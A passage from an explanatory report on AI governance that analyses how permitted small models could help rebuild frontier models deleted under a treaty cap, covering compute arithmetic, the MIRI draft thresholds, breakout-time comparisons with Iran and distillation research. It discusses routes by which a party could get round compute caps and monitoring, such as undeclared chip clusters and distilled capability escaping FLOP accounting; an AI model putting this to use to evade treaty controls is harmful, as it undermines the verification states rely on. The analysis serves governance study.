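# Rebuilding frontier AI from permitted small models: distillation, synthetic data and warm-starting

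## What a cap removes, what it leaves, and what rebuilding means

Several AI governance proposals would have states agree to cap the size or ability of AI models. A strict version would also delete the most capable models that exist when the agreement begins. Smaller models would remain, partly because they are useful and partly because so many people hold copies that nobody could recall them all. Those models could help someone rebuild what was deleted, because they can write training text and check answers, and their weights can serve as the starting point for a larger model. How much they help affects whether such an agreement could last, since a limit that one party can undo in weeks gives the others little security.

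We call the limit a *cap*. A *permitted model* is one that may lawfully exist and run under the cap. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models from before the cap, or a later model rebuilt to match one of them.

### How a model comes to exist, and what it costs

Most of the models at issue are large language models. Such a model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by adding the predicted token to the text and predicting again. To make each prediction, it converts the text to numbers and combines them with its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The parameters' values after training are the model's *weights*. In practice the weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, copy it or continue training it. Removing a model from the world therefore means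 destroying every copy.

Developers set the weights in stages. During *pre-training*, the model processes an enormous body of general text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more likely. *Post-training* refines the model in later stages, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. Running the finished model is called *inference* and does not change the weights.

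The size of a training run has its own unit, the *FLOP*: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out two approximations that make the totals easy to work out:

- training a model costs about 6 × parameters × tokens;
- generating text with it costs about 2 × parameters × tokens.

The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. Training adds a backward pass through the network to find out which weights caused the error. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, divides that pass into two calculations, one for how the error changes with a layer's weights and one for how it changes with the layer's inputs. Each takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is 6. *Optimally Allocating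 Compute Between Inference and Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, also puts the compute for a training token at about three times that for an inference token.

Both rules leave out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, this work starts to dominate in a large model at around 64,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models hold many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them, so the number to multiply in both rules is the number of parameters used per token, which can be a small part of the total.

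Training a model of 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of a trillion parameters on the same text takes a hundred times as much, 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the smaller model generates those 10 trillion tokens itself, that takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of one per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model. Generating the text therefore adds little to the total compute, but whether the text is good enough to train on is a separate question.

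Developers can use an existing model to build a new one in three main ways. *Distillation* trains a *student* model to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher* model, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. *Synthetic data* is training text that a model has written or rewritten, including its solutions to problems. *Warm-starting* initialises a new model with the weights of a trained one, often after enlarging the trained model, instead of with random numbers.

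### What a cap can limit

A *parameter cap* limits how many parameters a model may have. An inspector with the weights can count them, but the count doesn't show how long the developer trained the model, and a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on little. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters or only those it uses per token.

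A *training-compute cap* limits the FLOP used in training, and so limits the product of model size and the amount of training text. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as does training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. A compute cap treats the two models alike, whereas a parameter cap might allow only the smaller one.

A *capability cap* limits what a model can do on agreed tests. This kind of cap comes closest to what the parties care about. In principle, it is also the one preferred by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it,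 so a dangerous model would already exist by the time they found out. By contrast, a developer can estimate training compute before starting, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

A compute cap is convenient, but FLOP corresponds only loosely to ability, because better data and better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a compute limit on its own would not pause AI development at all, even if it were set below current practice, because progress would continue through those improvements. A permitted model can improve the data by writing, cleaning or grading training text, and a compute cap does not by itself restrain that.

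### A concrete case: the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is a full treaty text with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. The draft relies on a tiered cap on training compute and a limit on unsupervised hardware, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

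| Limit | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No post-training run may exceed it, nor any further training of a model older than the agreement |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need advance reporting, approved techniques and the consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
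| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must stand in declared, monitored facilities |

The upper limit is deliberately set below the frontier because nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce a dangerous system. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. At 2025 prices, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars, which is very little for the industry. Well-known models had already exceeded the limit, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it in mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the earliest being GPT-4. Both counts must have grown since.

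The margin also allows for algorithmic progress. The drafters use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year, and MIRI thinks recent progress has been faster. The team imagined the agreement entering into force one to two years after publication. At the estimated rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of two years would match one of 9 × 10^24 at the beginning, which is more than was used to train any of the three models just named. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods, because otherwise models trained under the same cap would become more capable over time.

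The lower thresholds have more practical grounds. Hobbyists will not reach 10^22 FLOP by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The drafters calculate that a cluster at the limit of 16 H100s, running at half its top speed, needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold in a week but would struggle to reach the prohibited one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has.

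Unlike a regime that deletes frontier models, the draft lets people keep using any model that predates the agreement, however large. Scher and colleagues allow this because developers have published the weights of many such models, so no authority could stop people from running them. An authority could still stop people from modifying them heavily, so the draft limits post-training separately. It is harder to decide how to count a chain of runs, or text that an older model wrote for a newer one. Published weights also constrain any stricter agreement. Governments could order a company to destroy weights held only on its own servers, but not weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded. The best model with published weights is therefore likely to survive as a starting point, whatever the treaty allows.

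### Rebuild time and the Iranian precedent

In arms control, *breakout time* measures how close a restricted party is to the thing it has given up. For Iran, it was the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts it at two to three months before the 2013 interim agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal extended it to about twelve months by limiting the number of centrifuges and the size and enrichment of the uranium stock. A former US official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) said the one-year target was meant to give other countries enough time to organise a response.

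For AI, the corresponding quantity is *rebuild time*, the time from a decision to break or leave the agreement until a frontier model exists again. Some advocates of an AI pause would set the cap in a similar way, by estimating how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones and lowering the cap until that time is long enough. One suggested figure is two to three years.

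The comparison with uranium enrichment is especially apt because most of the work of enrichment comes early. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, even though no weapon could use the 20 per cent material as it is. Training a permitted model may likewise complete part of the work needed to build a frontier model. Whether that part is nine-tenths or one-tenth has to be determined empirically, because it can't be inferred from the model's size.

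Knowledge is another store, and inspectors cannot seize it. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran exceeded its limits and gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials later judged that even a full return to those limits would no longer restore the one-year breakout time. By May 2025, US defence intelligence put breakout time at probably less than a week. The deal is now effectively defunct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Engineers who have trained a frontier model would likewise remember how they did it after the weights were gone.

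The comparison is also imperfect, and most of the differences count against an AI agreement. AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress may quicken as a builder nears the goal, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more. Models, unlike uranium, are also easy to copy and are not used up. Iran had never built a bomb, while the builders of a new frontier model would be repeating something already done. Even for Iran, breakout estimates were based on the use of declared plants, though US officials long thought a secret site more likely, and they measured capacity rather than intent.

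Hardware is the most obvious reason to expect a short rebuild. The MIRI draft leaves AI chips in operation under supervision, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this makes breakout too quick. If states scrapped the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more. At the drafters' assumed speed per chip, a government training on 100,000 H100s would, by a rough calculation, pass 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day and 10^26 in about twelve days. Real runs on large clusters are less efficient than that. Still, a state with its chips in place would spend much of the rebuild on work other than computation, such as preparing data and finding methods that work, and permitted models can help with both.

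### Why a short rebuild time makes restraint fragile

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the strategic consequence for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that both pause. Each gains from the pause but could gain more by advancing in secret, and each is deterred by the prospect that the other will find out in time to respond. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the pause is worth to it. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed reaches the most the countries would pay for when the response window is 6.89 months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because chips keep accumulating, and the agreement stops being supportable at month 18.9. If monitoring cost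 half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions about real countries. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months and frontier models are frozen, whereas a stricter regime would delete them. The scenario leaves out permitted models, but they would affect the same quantity. If everything else in the example stayed the same, any help that cut the initial twelve months by more than about 43 per cent would push the window below the critical value on the first day.

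The same problem affects exit clauses. The MIRI draft sets a notice period of twelve months for a departing state. Finke recommends four, arguing that if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up, members must be able to leave before it overtakes them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If the outside country already had its data centre and could rebuild a frontier model in two months, it could overtake members while a four-month notice period still bound them to the rules. Members would then have reason to demand the right to leave at once.

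### The wrong direction

The usual form of distillation gives no reason to think that permitted small models could be used to rebuild frontier ones. A company trains a large model at great expense, then uses it to teach a small one that is cheaper to run, aiming to lose as little ability as possible. After a cap has removed the large models, only small ones are left to act as teachers. A larger student that copied a small teacher perfectly would cost more but have the same ability and make the same errors.

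Anything beyond that has to come from outside the teacher's answers. The student may make better use of the same text because it is larger, or learn from human writing as well. A test that separates right answers from wrong ones can filter out the teacher's mistakes. Some permitted models may also have *inherited capability*, which is ability gained when their developers trained them on the outputs of a larger model, so they retain some of what the deleted frontier models could do.

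A teacher model that cannot raise a student above its own level could still save the builder time. If it brings the student to that level with a tenth of the usual computation, the builder can start sooner on the harder work of surpassing the teacher. The overall saving depends on how much of the total work goes into reaching the teacher's level.

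## How distillation works when the teacher is smaller than the student

A teacher's probabilities give a student more information than ordinary text, which shows only which word came next. Copying them reduces the training the student needs as long as the teacher is better than the student. In a rebuild, the student has to become better than the teacher, so copying becomes less useful, and eventually harmful, as training goes on.

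### The loss, worked through for one word

Take the unfinished sentence "She poured the tea into the", and suppose that only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| bowl | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the next word in the text is "mug". Training reduces a number called the *loss*. In ordinary training, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student gave to the actual next word, here −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The loss would be zero if the student put all its probability on "mug", so the update raises the probability of "mug" and lowers the probabilities of the other two words. An update from a single sentence is misleading here, because "cup" is the more common word. The student reaches the right proportions only after many similar sentences, when the updates average out.

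The distillation loss takes the logarithms for all three words and weights them by the teacher's probabilities:

−(0.6 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.4 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.99

This loss is lowest, at about 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The update now raises the probability of "cup" and slightly lowers those of "mug" and "bowl", so the student learns from one sentence proportions that it would otherwise have to estimate from many. It learns the teacher's mistakes just as efficiently. If a small teacher gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia, distillation pushes the student towards Sydney too.

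Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the general form as follows, with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary:

distillation loss = −τ² × Σ (teacher's probability at τ) × ln (student's probability at τ)

A model gives each token a raw score, divides the scores by the *temperature* τ, and then converts them into probabilities. At τ = 2 the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives the unlikely words more weight. At τ = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The factor τ² keeps the updates at a similar size when the temperature changes. Adjusting the temperature seems unnecessary for language models. Busbridge and colleagues got the best students at τ = 1 for every size they tried. Their explanation is that a sentence usually has many valid continuations, and the student needs to learn the original proportions.

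Developers often combine the two losses:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

The weight λ sets how much the student trains to match the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next word in the text. It ranges from 0, where the student trains only on the text, to 1, where it trains only on the teacher's predictions. A low λ limits how much a weak teacher can harm the student.

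### Learning from sampled text, or from the student's own attempts

Computing the distillation loss requires the teacher's probabilities, and the two models normally have to divide text into the same tokens. Neither requirement is a serious obstacle when the teacher is a permitted model with public weights. Companies that sell access to a frontier model usually reveal much less, and then the student can train only on text sampled from the teacher, using the ordinary loss, as if a person had written it. Over many samples, "cup" would appear about six times in ten, so the student still learns the proportions, but more slowly.

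This works only if the teacher samples words in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. If it always picks the most likely word, the student trains only on "cup". Busbridge and colleagues trained some students on the teacher's top choice alone and found them overconfident about real text. More training of this kind made the overconfidence worse.

A student that learns from text it did not write has another weakness. When it is running, it must continue from its own words, including its own mistakes, and it may have seen few passages like those in training. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the text:

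1. The student continues a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the continuation and gives its own probabilities at each position.
3. The loss compares the two sets of probabilities, and an update moves the student towards the teacher.
4. The updated student makes new attempts.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) isolates the difference by giving both models the same prompts and changing only which model generates the text. The usual loss here is the *reverse* divergence, the sum over tokens of (student's probability) × ln (student's probability ÷ teacher's probability). In the tea example it is about 0.09. The student's probabilities are now the weights, so the largest penalties fall on words to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one.

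Developers rarely compute the whole sum. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version compares the two models only on the token the student generated, and a fuller version compares them on the few tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. On-policy distillation began as a post-training method, but *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it in mid-training, between pre-training and post-training. In that method, the student continues passages from the training text for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the 16 most likely tokens at each step.

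More relevant feedback doesn't help if it comes from a worse model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3 per cent. On-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50 per cent.

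### A scaling law for distillation

Developers can predict fairly well how good a student will become with a given teacher, within the range they have tested. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The teacher could be smaller or larger than the student. In one set of experiments they used six teachers and varied the size and training of the students, and in another they used four student sizes and varied the teachers. They used only the distillation loss (λ = 1) to separate the teacher's effect from that of the text.

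From 697 runs they fitted a formula for the student's loss on human text it had not seen:

S = T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

g = T^(−c₀) × [1 + (T / (d₁ × U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| S | The student's loss after distillation | |
| T | The teacher's loss on the same kind of text | |
| U | The loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on as many tokens | |
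| N, D | The student's parameters, and the tokens used to distil it | |
| g | How hard the teacher is for this student to copy | |
| A, α | How copying improves with a larger student | 2,243 and 0.321 |
| B, β | How copying improves with more text | 24,181 and 0.637 |
| γ | How the effects of size and text combine | 0.764 |
| c₀ | How much harder a better teacher is to copy | 2.549 |
| d₁ | The ratio of T to U that marks the change between strong and weak teachers | 1.315 |
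| f₁, c₁ | How abrupt that change is, and how steeply g falls beyond it | 0.090 and 522.6 |

In the formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. It matches the measured losses to within about one per cent. The formula has no separate terms for the teacher's size and training because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

The factor g accounts for the *capacity gap*, the finding that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher's loss T falls, T^(−c₀) rises, so the penalty for imperfect copying grows. Past some point, it grows faster than the teacher improves. The gap is in learning capacity, and size is only part of that, since a teacher can also be too far ahead because it trained for longer. In a rebuild, the mismatch is reversed. The teacher's loss is high compared with what the student could reach alone, so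 g falls almost to zero, and the student copies the teacher nearly perfectly and ends up at the teacher's level.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which grows with the size of the student. With enough compute or text, ordinary training always catches up. Distillation is also worth doing only if the teacher already exists or will be used for more than one student. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, it would do better to spend that compute on training the student directly.

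A rebuilder with a permitted model meets the condition about the teacher, and its large student raises the compute level up to which distillation could do better than ordinary training. Distillation reportedly saves about a quarter of the compute for a student of 500 million parameters and about half for one of 10 billion. These figures must exclude the compute used to train the teacher, since the same work shows distillation doing worse than ordinary training when it is included. They also assume the best teacher for each student, and stronger students need stronger teachers. For a student of 1.82 billion parameters, only the teachers with the most training compute, 10^21 FLOP, gave a better result than ordinary training. The teacher that would halve the compute needed for a frontier student is therefore one of the models that the cap has removed.

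### A student much larger than its teacher

The formula can be applied to such a student directly. It needs U, for which Busbridge and colleagues fitted a second formula to 73 ordinary training runs:

U = 1.22 + (3,355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452

The same formula gives T when N and D describe the teacher. The table shows the results for two pairs of models.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's loss | Student's loss, distilled | Student's loss, ordinary training |
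|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 2.37 | 2.37 | 1.97 |
| 10 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.55 |

A loss of 2.37 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.97 to about 7. By this calculation, the larger student would lose its whole advantage if it imitated the smaller model to the end of training.

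The second pair is only an illustration, and no data support its exact figures. Its student is about 80 times larger than any model in the experiments and is trained on about 20 times as much text. Even for the first pair, the formula can never predict a student better than its teacher, because it adds a positive penalty to the teacher's loss. In the experiments, some students did outperform teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters, when the student was larger than the teacher and had enough compute.

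The advantage faded as the amount of distillation text grew further and the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's. A large network can represent any function that a smaller one of the same kind can, so with enough examples the student ends up reproducing the teacher, including its errors. Busbridge and colleagues don't explain why the student does better than the teacher before that point. Their evidence is also about predicting web text. Most of their models scored close to chance on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, so the formula is little help in predicting the abilities that make a frontier model worth rebuilding.

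### Stopping early and mixing in real text

A sensible rebuilder would use a small teacher only at the start of training. In *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024), a student with 2.8 billion parameters learned from a mixture of the real text and the probabilities of a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters for the first 36,000 training steps, then from the text alone. After 146,000 steps, it overtook a model trained ordinarily for 208,000. Running the teacher slowed the early steps by about an eighth, so the saving in computation was about 28 per cent. That is a *compute multiplier* of about 1.4, meaning that training without the teacher takes 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same ability.

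Distilling from the teacher for the whole run worked worse than ordinary training. Averaged over 28 benchmarks, the teacher scored 42.6, the student distilled for the whole run 44.4, the model trained without a teacher 47.3, and the student whose distillation stopped early 47.9.

Rawat and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between noise and error. The teacher's probabilities are less noisy than single next words, but they are wrong wherever the teacher misjudges the language. A small model judges easy passages well, and networks tend to learn easy material first, so a weak teacher helps most early in training. A test on summarising news articles fits this account. At the end of the teaching phase, the student scored 6.8 to the ordinary model's 6.2 on articles that the teacher handled well, but 0.58 to its 0.71 on the hardest ones. By the end of training, the student had caught up on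 the hardest articles.

However, that student was less than twice the size of its teacher, and the size gap in a rebuild would be much larger. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, varied this gap using models of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and a mixed loss. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter student as changes relative to ordinary training, when student and teacher had each trained on 50 billion tokens. Positive numbers are improvements.

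| Teacher's parameters | Prediction of text like the training text | Prediction of other kinds of text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7 billion | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8 billion | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8.0 billion | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |

Small teachers help a little on unfamiliar text, but the benefit shrinks as the size gap grows, and little remains when the student is about eleven times larger. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because Lu and Liu chose the best teacher weight separately for each measure. For teachers smaller than this student, the best weight was 0.2, the lowest they tried, in every case but one, where it was 0.4. On the rows with losses, a weight of zero would have been better still. The student also trained on only about six tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is twenty. A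 frontier model trains on far more text, so it needs a teacher's estimates less.

### Students that surpassed their teachers

Researchers had seen students overtake their teachers well before these experiments. In 2018 Furlanello and colleagues used *self-distillation* to train "born-again" networks, in which a trained model teaches a new one of the same design, which then teaches the next. Two years later Xie and colleagues introduced "noisy student" training for image recognition. A teacher labels many unlabelled images, which are combined with human-labelled ones. A student at least as large as the teacher then learns from both, randomly distorted to make its task harder.

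Both studies are closer to a rebuilder's situation than most later work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the students in both started from random weights and had access to true labels. The same is true of a model that a rebuilder trains from scratch on human text. The recent measurements for language models suggest a modest gain. Lu and Liu gave a student of 1.7 billion parameters a teacher identical to it except for the random seed. The student improved by 1.0 per cent on familiar text, 3.5 per cent on other text and 1.5 per cent on benchmarks.

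A newer form of self-distillation gives the teacher more information than the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which one model plays both roles. The model acts as the teacher when it is given something extra, such as a worked demonstration or feedback on the attempt, and as the student it learns to give the same answer without that help. This suits a developer who has no stronger model to learn from. The improvement then depends on the source of the extra information, so if that source is a check on whether the answer was right, the model is in effect learning from the check.

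The most striking results came from Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who were studying a different problem. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model to stand in for the people. They first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. It then labelled new examples, and a much larger model learned from its labels, errors and all. As a ceiling, they trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers. Their measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

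(student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half of the performance gap between the two. This rose to nearly 80 per cent with an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for keeping its confident answers when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. The models in these experiments differed in pre-training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried a range of methods on openly available models, and only a version of the confidence term showed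 possible signs of a consistent benefit.

Burns and colleagues argue that in the GPT-4 result, the large model could already do the tasks after pre-training, and the tiny model's labels only had to indicate which of its abilities to use. If so, the result is less encouraging for a rebuilder than it looks, because the tiny model did not give the large one those abilities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the effect to complementary knowledge, which would explain how a student with 60 per cent accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70 per cent and reach 75. On this view, the additional correct answers come from what the student learned before the weak teacher trained it.

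### The pre-trained student that a rebuilder lacks

Later studies have mostly kept the same design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, describes the standard procedure with a large pre-trained model as the student. Pre-training is the expensive part of making a frontier model, and a rebuilder has not yet done it. These results therefore apply to rebuilding only if a small teacher can also help a large model that has learned little.

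Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took snapshots saved during the pre-training of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained each snapshot on labels from a model of about a billion parameters. The task was to judge which answers were more helpful or less harmful. Students made from the earliest snapshots failed to beat the smaller model, but later ones did, after which performance levelled off and fluctuated.

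For Pythia, the failures covered roughly the first 15 snapshots, which represent only about the first 3 per cent of pre-training because its developers saved snapshots much more often at the start. Weak labels became useful this early on an easy task, but they can't bring out an ability that appears late in pre-training until the model has it. The experiment also froze the student's network and trained only a simple final layer on top, so the student could use only features it already had. It is therefore a good test of elicitation but a poor test of whether a small teacher can help build new features.

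Yao and colleagues also prove, for a simplified mathematical model of learning, that a student starting from random weights makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. A student that pre-training has placed near the right answer can surpass its weak supervisor, but the supervisor's errors limit how far it can improve. The proof assumes a task too hard to learn from scratch with the available examples. It helps explain why pre-training matters, but it can't rule out a useful head start of the kind that Rawat and colleagues measured.

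Once a large model does exist, a small one can save a lot of work in post-training. Feng and colleagues found a way round the damage that their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had done. The teacher had improved through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Instead of copying the finished teacher, they compared it with its own earlier version and passed on only the change:

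signal for a token = ln (probability after reinforcement learning) − ln (probability before)

A positive value means that reinforcement learning made the token more likely. The student generates its own attempts and learns to favour tokens with positive values, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter student that had dropped to about 50 per cent under imitation rose from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter student that was already far better than the teacher rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent.

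The method also took little compute. A student of 1.7 billion parameters gained ten points in about 4 hours on eight A100 chips. Another group got a comparable result by running reinforcement learning directly on the same model, but used 32 such chips for at least a week. Distillation therefore took less than a hundredth of the chip time, though this comparison leaves out the compute used to improve the small teacher. A rebuilder could improve the teacher in advance, on a permitted model, if the agreement's limits on post-training allowed it.

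A small teacher can therefore speed up the beginning and end of a rebuild. At the beginning, it provides cleaner training targets than raw text. This gave a compute multiplier of about 1.4 when the student was less than twice the teacher's size, and would probably give less with a larger gap. At the end, the teacher can help bring out and direct abilities the student already has. Most of pre-training happens in between, when the student has to learn things the teacher never did. Continuing to imitate the teacher at that stage makes the final model worse, so the builder needs better text, better initial weights, or the full amount of compute.

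## What small models have already inherited from the frontier

A small model's usefulness as a teacher depends on its capability, which its size only roughly indicates. Some years into an agreement, a developer might train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on human writing and whatever text other permitted models can produce. Another model of the same size might date from 2026 and have been trained partly on millions of solutions written by a frontier model. A parameter cap would allow both, and a training-compute cap would treat them alike if their training runs used the same amount of computation. But the older model would probably be more capable, because it learned from a frontier model that no longer exists.

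### Why training compute misses inherited capability

Inherited capability depends on computation that someone else has already done. When a developer trains a frontier model by reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem, and on hard problems most attempts fail. If one in 50 succeeds, the developer has to run all 50, but a student model can then train on the one success. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so a student of the same size uses as much compute as generating three attempts, and a smaller student uses less.

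A strong teacher saves work in other ways too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four: the teacher can write new problems and answers, supply step-by-step reasoning, clean other training text, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student's FLOP count includes none of the computation that produced the teacher's abilities.

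One well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a *reasoning model*, one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to further train several smaller, already pre-trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), around 4 billion tokens are enough for this. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. That is also less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a developer to report a run.

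The table shows how much of R1's performance the students kept. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
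| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student stays within 14 points of its teacher. The losses on the harder tests are much larger. On GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter student keeps about four-fifths of R1's margin over random guessing, the 7-billion student about half and the 1.5-billion student about a fifth. Differences of a few points mean little here, because a separate dataset from Epoch AI lists the 14-billion student's GPQA Diamond score as 48 per cent instead of 59.

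In the same dataset, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond with Alibaba's own post-training and 62 per cent after training on R1's outputs. The 15-point gain can't all be credited to R1, because Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, had already reached 56 per cent in November 2024, two months before R1 came out. The finished QwQ-32B followed in March 2025 and beat the Qwen2.5 model trained on R1's outputs by 48 to 41 on a broad index of abilities. So a model that size could have achieved a good part of the gain by other means, though using R1's outputs was cheap and quick.

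Abilities can also pass from one student model to another. CNAS points out that once one developer has distilled a frontier model's abilities into a model and published it, every other developer can distil from that model. This blurs the distinction between the two kinds of permitted model, because a developer may train a model from scratch under the cap and still use text from a 2026 model that learned from a frontier one. The new model would inherit some of the frontier model's methods, along with mistakes from both earlier models.

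### How good small models are in late 2026

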